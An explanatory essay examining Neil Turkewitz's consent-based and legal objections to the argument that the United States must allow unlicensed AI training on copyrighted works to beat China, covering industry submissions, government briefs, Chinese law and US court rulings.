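# Neil Turkewitz's rejection of the US–China race argument for loosening copyright

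## The claim that copyright could cost the United States the AI race

To train large AI models, companies copy enormous numbers of books, articles and other works, often without asking the rightsholders (the people and companies that own the copyright). Many rightsholders in the United States have sued, and the companies have replied that the law already allows this copying. OpenAI and some US officials also argue that the United States must permit unlicensed training (training an AI model on copyrighted works without the rightsholders' permission) or lose its lead in AI to China. Neil Turkewitz, a copyright advocate, rejects this claim, known here as the race argument. His objections concern the law, the consent of authors and the idea of a race itself.

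Turkewitz came to the subject from the record industry. He spent 29 years at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the trade body of the US record labels, and left in 2016 as its executive vice president for international affairs. Sherman (2016), in *A Tribute To RIAA's Neil Turkewitz And An Extraordinary Career*, credits him with leading the association's work on TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, and on the treaties that extended copyright to the internet. He now runs a consulting firm, works on copyright law and digital trade, and belongs to the Artist Rights Alliance, according to his biography on the International Center for Law & Economics' *Neil Turkewitz* page. In an article from his RIAA years, he called intellectual property "a powerful protector of individual dignity and fundamental human rights", so his case for it was not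 purely commercial even then. His long experience of how copyright works across borders lends weight to his views, but he gained it representing an industry that stood to benefit from stronger copyright protection.

### Why training raises a copyright question

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. It learns to do this from billions of written works. The developer first collects and stores the text, then copies it again at the training stage and converts it into numbers that represent the meanings of words and their relations to one another. The model learns patterns from these numbers. It answers users' questions only later, at the output stage. This account follows the Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), which follows a federal judge's description. US law gives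 a copyright owner the exclusive right to reproduce the work, so copying for training needs permission unless an exception applies.

The exception on which the companies rely is fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission and that courts apply case by case. Judges invented it and Congress later wrote it into the Copyright Act. A court has to consider four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
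- the nature of the copyrighted work;
- how much of the work the user took, and how substantial that part was;
- the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

No single factor decides a case, but purpose and market effect usually matter most. To assess purpose, courts ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something with a new aim or character rather than merely taking the original's place. OpenAI argues in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that training is transformative and does not substitute for the works or harm their markets. Giella (2026) reported in late November, in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, that the courts had not settled the matter.

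None of the four fair use factors concerns a rival country. The list is not exhaustive, though, and the Supreme Court held in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) that the market factor can include the public benefits the copying is likely to produce. If competition with China is relevant to a fair use case, it probably falls under that factor. Otherwise the race argument is about what the law should be, while the claim that training is fair use is about what the law already is. The two claims often appear together, but one can accept either and reject the other. Someone might think that current law forbids unlicensed training and that Congress should change the law because of China, or that current law allows such training and that China is irrelevant.

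### What OpenAI and Google asked for

The race argument suited a request for public comment that the US government issued in early 2025. On 23 January President Trump ordered his advisers to prepare an AI Action Plan, and on 6 February the government asked for comments of up to fifteen pages, due by 15 March. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025) lists intellectual property among some twenty possible topics. The plan's stated purpose was to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to spare private companies unnecessarily burdensome requirements. Anyone who wanted looser copyright rules therefore had a good reason to describe copyright as a burden on dominance, whatever other arguments there were for loosening it.

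The government published 10,068 responses to the AI Action Plan consultation, after removing duplicates and submissions that did not address the request. The total comes from *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, a web page by NITRD, the federal office that collected the responses. They cover many subjects, from chips to export controls, so the total does not measure opinion on copyright.

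OpenAI's response, sent on 13 March and signed by its vice president of global affairs, Lehane (2025), discusses China throughout. The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently released a reasoning model called R1, which OpenAI took as a sign that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". OpenAI listed four strategic advantages that it believed China had. One is that China, as an authoritarian state, can marshal data, energy, talent and money quickly. Another is that it can use the Belt and Road programme of foreign infrastructure to press other countries to adopt its AI. A third is that China benefits when individual American states regulate AI in ways that bind only domestic firms.

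OpenAI called the remaining advantage "copyright arbitrage". Some democracies, including the United States, have no statute that clearly protects AI training, while others, such as the European Union, let rightsholders opt out. OpenAI argued that China is unlikely to respect either arrangement and "already likely has access to all the same data". On this argument, copyright limits put American developers at a disadvantage to Chinese ones while giving authors little protection.

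In the chapter on copyright, OpenAI first defended training as fair use under existing law and credited fair use with much of the success of American AI. It criticised the EU's text and data mining exceptions, which allow copying for computer analysis under set conditions, because their opt-outs make access to data less predictable. It then made a national security argument, writing that there is "little doubt" Chinese developers will enjoy unfettered access to data, including copyrighted data. If they do, and American companies have no fair use access, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".

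After that sentence the requests themselves look modest. OpenAI asked the government to:

- shape international discussions of copyright, so that "less innovative countries" cannot impose their rules on American firms;
- assess how much data American firms have, and whether other countries are restricting it;
- open up more data that the government holds or supports;
- monitor domestic debates and lawsuits, and intervene where "fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk".

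OpenAI wanted the government to help preserve fair use in the courts. It did not ask for a statute, although it had just named the lack of one as a source of Chinese advantage. Its public announcement still presented the whole copyright strategy as a way to "avoid forfeiting our AI lead to the PRC", the People's Republic of China (OpenAI, 2025).

Google responded on the same day and wanted much the same thing for a different reason. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) covers copyright in one paragraph, under a heading about access to data for "fair learning". Google wrote that fair use and text and data mining exceptions have been critical to AI, that they allow training on publicly available copyrighted material "without significantly impacting rightsholders", and that they spare developers negotiations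 that are often unpredictable, imbalanced and lengthy. It gave the example of a system that searches research papers for new hypotheses and so needs to be able to read them.

That paragraph does not mention China. Google mentioned it a little further on, under patents, where it noted that US patent grants to China had grown by over 30% in a year and warned that foreign owners of mistakenly granted patents could block American companies. The submission does refer to a general rivalry ("We are in a global AI competition, and policy decisions will determine the outcome"), and Google repeated the theme in the blog post that announced it, again without naming China. A reader could apply that theme to the copyright request, but Google did not, and it would be wrong to count the company as a proponent of the race argument in the form that OpenAI gave it.

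### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the race argument needs four premises:

1. Chinese developers have unrestricted access to data.
2. Without fair use, US developers would lack comparable data.
3. That gap would decide the race.
4. Losing the race would be worse than the cost of unlicensed training to rightsholders.

If all four hold, the United States has a strong reason to permit unlicensed training. OpenAI's famous sentence covers only the first three, in much condensed form.

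OpenAI pointed to the Chinese state's support for critical industries and concluded that unfettered access to data would follow, but it did not show that it would. The conclusion could mean that Chinese law permits copying the data, or that the law forbids it and nobody enforces the law. Each claim requires different evidence.

The claim that losing fair use means losing the data is weaker, because a developer without fair use can still buy licences, use works whose copyright has expired, and use government data. OpenAI partly conceded this when it wrote that government data would matter most if copyright rules tightened. Losing fair use would leave developers without comparable data only if licences cost too much or took too long to arrange. Google's complaint about negotiations makes this kind of argument. OpenAI similarly argued that the EU's opt-outs were hardest on newer firms with small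 budgets, but it did not explain why a company of its own size could not pay.

Parts of OpenAI's submission suggest that a gap in data may not decide the race. It lists copyright as one of four Chinese advantages, along with energy, money and chips. The company also told the government that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, or I = k log R, where I is intelligence, R is resources and k is a constant. Halving R therefore lowers I by k log 2, however large R was. OpenAI added that it had found another way to raise a model's intelligence, by giving it more computing power while it works on an answer. Because the formula combines data with computing power, it doesn't show what a shortage of data alone would do. It does suggest a handicap that a developer might make up elsewhere, which is a much weaker claim than that the race would be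 "effectively over".

Whether losing the AI race would be worse than the harm to rightsholders is a value judgement, and OpenAI never made it openly. It described the race as one between democratic and autocratic AI, and put the harm close to zero by arguing that training does not erode the commercial value of the works. It also argued that strict American rules would do authors little good because Chinese developers would copy their works anyway. American rules would indeed not get authors paid by Chinese developers, but OpenAI did not address what American developers would owe them.

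### The argument in government

President Trump took up the theme in a speech in Washington on 23 July 2025, the day his administration released the AI Action Plan. He said that a person who reads an article gains knowledge without "violating copyright laws", and that AI should be able to draw on the same pool of knowledge, though "you can't copy or plagiarize an article". Mostly, he argued that paying for every work is "not doable" because it would take thousands of contracts.

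Trump argued for parity with China. "China's not doing it," he said in the Institute for Policy Innovation's transcript, *President Trump's Comments on Copyright & AI (excerpt)*, and a country that wants to beat China has to "play by the same set of rules". He assumed, without offering support, that Chinese developers pay nobody. In the same remarks he said that the United States was leading China "very substantially", four months after OpenAI had called the lead narrow. A wide lead counts against the claim that copyright is already holding American firms back, but it counts less against the fear of a future ruling, because American developers built that lead while treating unlicensed training as lawful.

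The speech went well beyond the plan. Although the plan names China as a key rival, Publishers Weekly's *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law* (2025) found that it mentions intellectual property only once in its 23 pages, in a passage about security risks to American companies. Officials then told Politico that the administration wanted the courts to decide whether training is legal.

That became written policy on 20 March 2026, when the White House (2026) sent Congress a framework for AI legislation. The administration said it believed that training on copyrighted material "does not violate copyright laws". It acknowledged arguments to the contrary, left the question to the courts, and asked Congress not to influence their decision. It also suggested that Congress let rightsholders bargain collectively with AI companies without antitrust liability, but did not settle when a licence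 is necessary. Collective bargaining would replace many small contracts with a few large ones, which would fairly directly address the difficulty that Trump had called insurmountable.

The framework does not mention China. It has a chapter on "American AI dominance" and discusses national competitiveness, but neither bears on the copyright recommendations. If the administration believed that one adverse ruling would let China win the race, leaving the matter to judges would be a serious gamble. Perhaps it was confident of winning in court, or doubted that Congress would pass anything better. Either way, the policy does not fit well with the emergency OpenAI described.

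The Justice Department went further on 1 September 2026, when it filed a brief in the New York Times' case against OpenAI in federal court in Manhattan. The brief has only advisory weight, but it appears to be the first time the US government has taken a side in the lawsuits over AI training, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). Nearly all of it is ordinary copyright argument. The government's lawyers treated training and output as separate uses. They argued that training is extraordinarily transformative and shows nothing to the public, so it cannot take the place of a newspaper article. If a chatbot later reproduces an article, they said, a court can judge that output separately. They also rejected the theory that a flood of competing AI text counts as market harm when none of it closely resembles the original. They gave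 the example of the young Joan Didion, who typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked, and said nobody thinks she owed him money for her later books.

In the brief's opening pages, on the government's interest in the case, the Department of Justice's lawyers warned that rules which hinder AI development "give a competitive advantage to foreign adversaries who are not so encumbered", but they did not name China there or elsewhere in the brief. They added in a footnote that paid licensing would put American companies at a disadvantage against competitors in countries that do not consistently respect US intellectual property law. They did not say how large that disadvantage would be, and in the same footnote they declined to say whether licensing is feasible or would threaten the industry's existence. In discussing market effect, they cited national security once, as a public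 benefit, because language models can help officials analyse facts, including facts from news articles, but they did not mention a race there either.

Another part of the brief weakens the race argument. The lawyers wrote that a licensing requirement would hurt competition because "only the largest technology companies might have the capital necessary to pay". That may well be a good reason to worry about small developers, but if the largest companies can pay, they would keep their access to the data, and an American lead surely depends partly on OpenAI and Google.

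Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported that OpenAI has since cited the government's brief among twenty that support it, and that the publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling in early November. On its public page about the lawsuit, OpenAI now defends fair use by pointing to its benefits for medicine, small businesses and newsrooms, and does not mention China.

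## Turkewitz's objections: law, consent and the idea of a race

Turkewitz gave his general views on AI training in a 2023 interview and a 2024 essay, before OpenAI made the race argument to the White House. He was not replying to OpenAI or Google, so anything his views imply about China is an inference. The direct answers to OpenAI came from others, including a former diplomat, a newspaper group and a copyright blogger.

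### Consent

Turkewitz told Kahn (2023), in *Rihanna singing or an A.I.-generated fake?*, a magazine article about AI imitations of famous singers, that human values and ethics should guide policymakers, rather than legal technicalities, and that the cardinal principle should be the artist's consent. He asked "what kind of world are we creating" if everything in it comes from "the non-consenting use of materials". He also said that anyone who calls the legal implications clear "is making stuff up", but he was talking about voice imitation, which no statute or ruling then specifically addressed, so he was not conceding that the law on training is unsettled.

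If consent comes first, the race argument starts with the wrong question. An author who objects to an American developer copying their work without permission has the same reason to object whatever Chinese developers do. Turkewitz did not draw this conclusion himself, but it follows fairly directly from what he said.

A consent rule would not necessarily stop anyone from training a model. Kahn cites the singer Grimes, who invited everyone to use her voice in return for half the royalties on any successful song. He also points out that record labels could make consent to training a condition of signing a new artist. The label would then decide, and the artist would have agreed only to get a contract. This possibility is awkward for Turkewitz, who spent most of his career representing the labels.

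### A "thoroughly consumptive use"

Turkewitz's essay of 29 May 2024 puts the same idea in legal terms. *Responsible AI Starts with Licensing* (Kaufman, 2025) reprints the central passage to support its case for licensing. Kaufman is an executive at the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells licences. Turkewitz called training "a thoroughly consumptive use rather than a secondary one". A secondary use, such as photocopying a chapter for a class, leaves the main market for a work largely intact. Turkewitz wrote that a licence for AI training might be "a single transaction that exhausts the entire value of the underlying work".

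He concluded that authors must be free to refuse, and he ruled out four arrangements that would weaken that freedom:

- opt-outs, which allow the copying unless the author objects;
- non-voluntary licences, which let anyone use a work at a price the author does not negotiate;
- extended collective licensing, in which an organisation licenses the works of authors who never joined it;
- levies, which collect a general charge and share it among authors.

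Turkewitz argued that international law also requires consent. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, lets countries permit copying without permission only if the exception passes the three-step test. The exception must cover "certain special cases", must not conflict with "a normal exploitation of the work", and must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. Turkewitz accepted that a levy might reduce the harm to authors, which helps with the last condition, but he argued that training would conflict with normal exploitation even if authors were paid. He rejected opt-outs because the convention forbids formalities, meaning procedures that an author must complete to enjoy protection, and he regarded having to opt out as one.

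Turkewitz says only that training "might" exhaust a work's value, and the qualification matters. A novel still sells after a developer has trained a model on it, and a second developer can still want a licence. His claim is more plausible for work that a model's output can replace outright, such as background music, though the Justice Department's lawyers would not count dissimilar output as harm.

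A narrower version of the argument doesn't need the claim about exhaustion. Kaufman quotes the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, who wrote that markets for training data already exist, notably in news. If selling such licences is now a normal way to exploit a work, unlicensed training conflicts with that normal exploitation even when the work keeps its value elsewhere. This argument seems better, but if every use that somebody could license counted as normal exploitation, few exceptions would survive.

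None of the three conditions concerns what a rival country does. If Turkewitz is right about the test, a statute permitting unlicensed training to keep up with China would put the United States in breach of its treaties. Other governments evidently read the test differently. The convention also binds Japan, Singapore and the European Union, yet all three have written exceptions for computational analysis into their law (Sag 2025, *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*). The test is unlikely to decide the American lawsuits, since US judges apply the Copyright Act and not the convention itself.

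Turkewitz's strictness about consent weakens his own side's case against the race argument. OpenAI complained that Europe's opt-outs burden developers, while Turkewitz thought that opt-outs give authors too little. Without opt-outs, levies or compulsory licences, a developer has to reach a voluntary agreement with each rightsholder or with someone the rightsholder has chosen, which is the burden Google and Trump described. This makes the second premise of the race argument, that American developers would lack comparable data without fair use, more plausible than it would be under a looser scheme. Kaufman offers a partial answer. Developers have approached his organisation for material that is not online, and he argues that nobody gains an advantage by training on the same material as their competitors. That explains why some developers want to buy licences, but it doesn't show that they could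 afford to license everything they now copy for free.

### The rule of law

In *Should We Throw Copyright Under the Bus to Compete with China on AI?* (2025), Hugh Stephens, a former Canadian diplomat and retired Time Warner executive, compared OpenAI's position to legalising patent theft at home because patent infringement is rife in China. He acknowledged that China's courts had become more robust in protecting intellectual property, but that the country remained a "rule by law" state, in which the law is whatever the Communist Party's leadership decides at a given moment. He objected to the United States operating the same way, which he thought would undermine private property, fairness and transparency.

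Dozens of newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital argued similarly in an editorial that a firm commitment to owners' rights "is precisely what distinguishes the United States from communist China", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Battle over AI and Copyright Enters a New Phase* (2025). Eight Alden papers are suing OpenAI. David Newhoff, a copyright advocate, wrote more sharply in The Illusion of More's *Copyright and AI in a World of Whiplash Public Policy* that when Americans treat authors' works as fodder for machines, "we don't beat the CCP; we emulate it".

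The trouble with this objection is that fair use is itself law. A company that relies on it is asking a court to apply the Copyright Act, not to suspend it, whether or not the company wins. The defence is not frivolous either. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Kahn that courts had allowed Google to copy whole libraries to make them searchable because it did not distribute the copies, and that training was no different. He expected judges to be less tolerant of a model built to imitate one artist. The Justice Department's lawyers also defended training mainly on ordinary copyright grounds. Even Kaufman accepts that people can disagree in good faith about where fair use ends, although he dismisses the claim that all training is automatically fair. Stephens himself called the companies' defence "legally unproven", which is a weaker charge than theft.

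The charge of emulating China is weaker still. Sag lists several places that found legal room for this kind of copying, Israel through fair use and Japan, Singapore and the EU through express exceptions, and their legal systems are not like China's. He also wrote that if the Communist Party came to see copyright as an impediment to its AI ambitions, Chinese law would change almost instantly, "and very likely retrospectively". Such a change would be objectionable because of how it was made. A statute that Congress debated and passed, and that applied only to future copying, would respect the rule of law even if it gave authors nothing. It might still be a bad statute, and on Turkewitz's reading it would breach the Berne Convention.

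The objection does apply when someone cites competition with China as a reason to read existing law a particular way. Hwang and Levine, writing for Lawfare in June 2025, called the American lead "fragile" and the copyright suits an "existential threat" to leading American laboratories, partly because the potential penalties are so large. An article in Just Security likewise argued that hasty copyright rulings risked ceding leadership in AI to China. Ruinous penalties may be a good reason for Congress to cap damages, but they are not evidence that the copying was fair. A judge who counted national security as a public benefit would still need evidence that a particular ruling would harm it, and would have to weigh it against everything else in the case.

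OpenAI's request that the government intervene in lawsuits raised a related worry. It came a month after a court ruled against Ross Intelligence, a legal AI company, for copying a competitor's material. Columbia Journalism Review cites the reporter Ashley Belanger's suggestion that OpenAI was looking to Trump to avoid a similar outcome. If so, it got less than it might have hoped for, because the administration left the question to judges. The Recording Academy, which represents musicians, called that decision a concession to creators. The Justice Department later filed a brief supporting OpenAI, but that is an ordinary way for a government to argue about the law.

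### National interest and company interest

Stephens also called national security a "convenient catchphrase and pretext". He compared OpenAI's use of it with Trump's decision to override trade obligations to Canada because of fentanyl. US agents had seized less than 43 pounds of the drug at the Canadian border in 2024, compared with 21,148 pounds at the Mexican border. The comparison shows that a government can stretch the idea of an emergency, but not that OpenAI did so.

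Other critics looked at what the companies stood to gain. The technology journalist Brian Merchant, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, described a $160 billion company and a $2 trillion one invoking superiority over China "to justify eroding artists' already meager rights and protections". But he noted that only OpenAI had cast China as a foe. Axios' *AI firms push to use copyrighted content freely* (2025) drew less of a distinction, reporting that both companies had presented copyright as a matter of national security.

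The Internet Governance Project (2025) found the same mixture of motives elsewhere in OpenAI's submission. OpenAI wanted Chinese-made models banned in the countries that the Biden administration's export rules treated as closest to the United States, which the Project described as protectionism in "democratic garb". Such a ban would remove a cheap competitor from OpenAI's best markets whatever happened to copyright. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, also promoted the race. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he bought a full page in the Washington Post just after Trump's inauguration in January 2025 to tell him that "America Must Win the AI War".

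All this is a reason to ask OpenAI for evidence, but it does not show that OpenAI is wrong. A company can profit from a true claim, and the critics have interests too. Alden is a litigant, Kaufman's employer sells licences, and Stephens and Turkewitz both worked for the entertainment industry for years.

A company's past use of the same argument is more informative. The Illusion of More recounts a Senate hearing at which Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook employee, testified that Meta had opposed almost any serious regulation by claiming that China would win. Senator Amy Klobuchar said the earlier claims that consumer safeguards would harm national security had no basis. Newhoff concluded that Congress should not believe the same story about copyright. The testimony is a fair reason to distrust Meta, but a weaker one to distrust OpenAI. It is also easier to see how copyright could weaken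 models than how consumer protection could, because copyright can restrict the data that developers train on.

Stephens also accused OpenAI of "blatant hypocrisy" for protesting that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had used OpenAI's models to improve its own. This point is more about consent than security, since OpenAI evidently thinks that permission matters when a competitor learns from its product.

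The last premise of the race argument is that losing to China would be worse than the harm unlicensed training does to rightsholders. OpenAI put that harm close to zero, while Turkewitz suggests in his essay that rightsholders could lose the whole value of their work, and neither measured it. Turkewitz's interview suggests a more radical answer. If consent is a condition that developers must meet, rather than one interest to be weighed against others, no national benefit could outweigh it, and the premise fails even if OpenAI is right about everything else. He did not say whether he would go that far in a real emergency. He wrote, in a discussion of licensing schemes, that nothing "extraneous to the exercise of consent" should obstruct it, and he would presumably include competition with China.

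Some critics argue about the national interest itself. Newhoff counts the variety of American creative work as a source of the country's strength, and quotes Noah Webster's wish in 1783 that America be "as famous for arts as for arms". Stephens went further and predicted that a country that steals intellectual property "will always lose the race". But the United States gave foreign authors no copyright until 1891, and American publishers reprinted British novels freely while the country industrialised.

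An absolute right to refuse is also hard to defend, since governments take private land for roads and railways without the owner's consent, though they normally have to pay for it. If access to copyrighted books really were vital to national security, the natural remedy would be a compulsory licence with compensation. Turkewitz rejects compulsory licences, so this does not support his position, but it weakens OpenAI's more. The race argument weighs the harm of defeat against the harm of unlicensed training, and omits the option of taking the works and paying for them. More than four hundred film-makers, writers, actors and musicians made a related complaint in the AI Action Plan consultation. They wrote that the companies wanted a "special government exemption" "despite their substantial revenues and available funds".

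## Whether Chinese law, training data and US court rulings support the argument

On 24 June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the race argument in a social media post. "China is going to train on all the data regardless," he wrote, so the United States would lose without fair use. Sacks was describing what Chinese developers do, not what Chinese law allows. Bruni's *Training on Trial* includes the post among the doomsday predictions that both sides of the copyright dispute have made.

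### Chinese law on paper

Chinese copyright law has no text and data mining exception. Article 24 of the Copyright Law has a closed list of permitted uses that does not include AI training, according to the Chinese law firm Haiwen & Partners in the China chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*. The exceptions for private study and scientific research are too narrow to help a commercial developer much. Separate rules, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer generative AI to the public to train on lawfully sourced data and respect intellectual property. China also belongs to the Berne Convention, so it must give American novels the same protection as Chinese ones.

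As written, Chinese copyright law is stricter than American law, where fair use is open-ended. If the United States were to "play by the same set of rules", as Trump asked, American developers would lose fair use, their main defence.

Chinese judges have been more lenient than the statute suggests. The leading case concerns Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. A Hangzhou company ran a platform on which users could upload pictures of the character and train a LoRA, a small add-on that teaches a large image model a particular style. The Chinese licensee sued in February 2024 and won that September. Lou (2025), in *Develop-Fair Use for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the award as 30,000 yuan, or about $4,200. But the Hangzhou Internet Court considered fair use even though the defendant had not invoked Article 24. It reasoned that training may be fair if there is no evidence that the developer means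 to use the work's original expression, has affected the work's normal use, or has unreasonably harmed its owner. The appeal court upheld the result in December 2024 without ruling on that reasoning.

A Shanghai court ruled similarly in a case about images of Medusa. It held that training a LoRA, a small add-on to a model, on pictures does not necessarily infringe copyright, though outputs that reproduce the pictures may. Both cases involved small add-ons trained on pictures, which are very different from a language model trained on millions of books. Chambers describes the law as unsettled and reports that China's Supreme People's Court is drafting guidance.

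On 26 August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" policy, which calls for "copyright rules adapted to AI development" and for opening up publicly funded copyrighted content. A year later the Copyright Law still had no exception for training. If Sag is right that the Communist Party would change the law as soon as copyright got in its way, perhaps the Party does not yet see copyright as an obstacle. It would have little reason to if nobody enforces the law.

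Some Chinese experts want the law to be stricter. In July 2026 Hu Kaizhong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and deputy director of a research centre under the National Copyright Administration, argued that most AI training in China fails the legal standard for fair use. This was a scholar's opinion, and no court has adopted it. MLex's *Chinese scholar challenges AI industry's fair-use defense in copyright debate* (2026) adds that Chinese developers increasingly claim fair use, which they would hardly need to do if their access to data were unrestricted.

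### Enforcement in China

The case for Sacks's claim rests on enforcement. Hwang and Levine (2025), in *In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States's Greatest Hurdle*, point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek named Anna's Archive as a source of training text in a paper on one of its models. Anna's Archive is a "shadow library", an online collection that includes pirated books, and using it would break China's rules on training data. Because DeepSeek disclosed this openly while its chatbot refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square, Hwang and Levine infer that the Party cares more about models' output than about whose books they were trained on. They also note that the 2023 rules do not cover models kept for research or industrial use, although the Copyright Law still applies to those.

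Authors would find it hard to enforce the law themselves. Chinese developers must disclose their data sources to regulators during inspections but do not have to publish their datasets, and courts mostly infer what a model was trained on from a suspicious output. If a model was trained on a book but never reproduces it, the author may have no evidence. Stephens, in *Copyright Litigation in China*, quotes the US Trade Representative's complaint that reform of intellectual property enforcement there remained slow in 2024, although he thinks Chinese courts are improving quickly.

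DeepSeek's use of pirated books doesn't set China apart as clearly as Hwang and Levine suggest, because American developers used them too. Anthropic and Meta had to defend the practice in court.

Rightsholders have also begun to pursue Chinese developers. In February 2026 the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big Hollywood studios, sent a letter to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, about its video generator Seedance. Such a letter doesn't compel the recipient to do anything by itself, but it does put the recipient on notice. In the United States, a company that carries on after a warning risks a finding that it infringed deliberately, which raises the maximum damages from $30,000 to $150,000 per work. In China, a platform that ignores a valid notice can become jointly liable for the further harm. Both rules give a company reason to filter what its users generate,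 but they don't give the studios a say over the films it trained on.

Disney is suing MiniMax, another Chinese developer, in an American court, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026). MiniMax is also in one of the pending Chinese cases that may decide whether training itself infringes. A Chinese company that wants American customers has to heed American rulings to some degree, although Just Security's article on the copyright suits assumed that only American companies would. An American court would still struggle to police copying done on servers in China.

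Chinese law therefore contradicts the first premise of the race argument, that Chinese developers have unrestricted access to data. It is plausible that they have such access in practice, but there is little public evidence of it.

China has no permissive statute for Congress to match, which helps Turkewitz's argument. The United States could match only China's failure to enforce its own law, and the rule-of-law objection is most persuasive against doing that. The Ultraman judgment helps him less, because the Hangzhou court used nearly the same words as the Berne Convention's three-step test and concluded that training could pass it. Turkewitz believes that training without consent fails the test even when authors are paid.

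### What American courts have decided

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled in the same week of June 2025 that training language models was fair use on the facts before them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that Anthropic's use of pirated books to build a general-purpose library was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria did not think the unlawful origin of Meta's copies settled whether its training was fair use.

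They disagreed more deeply about market harm. The authors argued that AI-generated books could flood the market and reduce demand for their own, even if no generated book copied any of theirs. Alsup found this too speculative, but Chhabria took it seriously and ruled for Meta only because the authors had not produced the evidence. According to Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, Chhabria's view is that training is usually not fair use and that Meta won because of poor lawyering on the other side. A better-prepared group of authors might well win before the same judge.

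The first appeal ruling came on 29 September 2026, in a case about a much smaller system. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judges' opinions. ROSS trained it on some 25,000 memos written by a contractor, who took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw service. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld a ruling that this was not fair use. ROSS had wanted to replace Westlaw, charged similar prices and won over some of its customers. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, calls the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stresses that ROSS's system did not generate new text.

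ROSS lost despite making a version of the race argument. In March 2026 it told the judges that finding fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security because the government relies heavily on AI models, as Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reported. The facts also show that a company can lose on fair use and still have access to the data. The judicial opinions were free for anyone to use, and the contractor borrowed headnotes because they made it easy to frame questions. Its lawyers could presumably have written the questions without them, at greater expense.

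Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect rightsholders to test the decision's reasoning against generative AI almost immediately.

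None of these rulings binds Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the newspapers' and authors' cases against OpenAI in Manhattan. The defendants have asked him to rule in their favour on fair use without a trial, which the plaintiffs oppose.

### What the data would cost

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the *Bartz* case, or $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works. Lou regards the $3,000 as a price signal for training licences, but it is a poor one because the money settles claims over past copying, up to 25 August 2025, and gives Anthropic no right to train on anything in future. Anthropic was also paying to avoid the risk of a much larger award. American law allows damages of between $750 and $150,000 per work, so a jury could in theory have awarded anything from $375 million to $75 billion.

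Sag told the government in the AI Action Plan consultation that Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and that the New York Times would need about 158,500 years to print that much text. If books average 100,000 words, the works in the Anthropic settlement would total about 65 billion tokens, less than half a percent of Llama 3's training data. Paying for all 15 trillion tokens at the settlement's rate would cost about $350 billion. The actual cost would surely be far lower, because nobody would pay book prices for product pages and forum posts, and some of the text is free to use.

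The negotiations that Google and Trump complained about may be a bigger obstacle than price. Hwang and Levine add that nobody knows how to measure what one source contributes to a model, that creators would have to accept a common price, and that no central body exists to issue the licences. They consider licensing on this scale impossible in practice, even for the richest companies. Sag calls it "a fantasy", but accepts that licences are useful for obtaining premium material from behind paywalls.

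The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightsholders, told Stein in October that robust licensing markets already exist. Its brief cites deals that OpenAI made with the Associated Press and Axel Springer, several by record companies, and one between the New York Times and Amazon. The Times is also suing OpenAI, so it evidently objects to the terms more than to AI. But the brief gives no prices, and licences from a few dozen willing publishers would not cover the whole web. Chinese developers have the same difficulty in principle. According to Chambers, they increasingly negotiate for training content case by case, and China has no collective scheme for licensing it in bulk.

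A middle way is to buy books and scan them, as Anthropic did for some of its books. Bruni cites the legal scholar Edward Lee, who observed that this cost the company "many millions of dollars", far less than the settlement. A small start-up might not be able to afford this, but the largest companies could. This route still depends on fair use, because owning a book does not by itself give anyone the right to copy it.

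The second premise, that American developers would lack comparable data without fair use, would probably hold if they lost the defence completely and Congress did nothing. It does not hold for the narrower defeats they have suffered in court, over pirated libraries and a direct competitor's headnotes. *Bartz* gives Turkewitz little support, though, because a developer that buys and scans a novel has paid for one copy without getting the author's consent.

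Sag also raised the possibility that training could move abroad, which complicates the argument for both sides. A company could train its model in Japan, Singapore or Israel, where he considers the law friendlier, and then serve American customers, because in his view a trained model is not a copy of the works it learned from. American authors would then get nothing from a strict ruling at home. But the countries he expected to gain are friendly to the United States, and the companies could remain American. Hwang and Levine name the same three countries as safe havens, yet still call such an exodus a gift to China. Moving would be slow and expensive, since by their count three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputers are in the United States.

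### Whether data would decide the race

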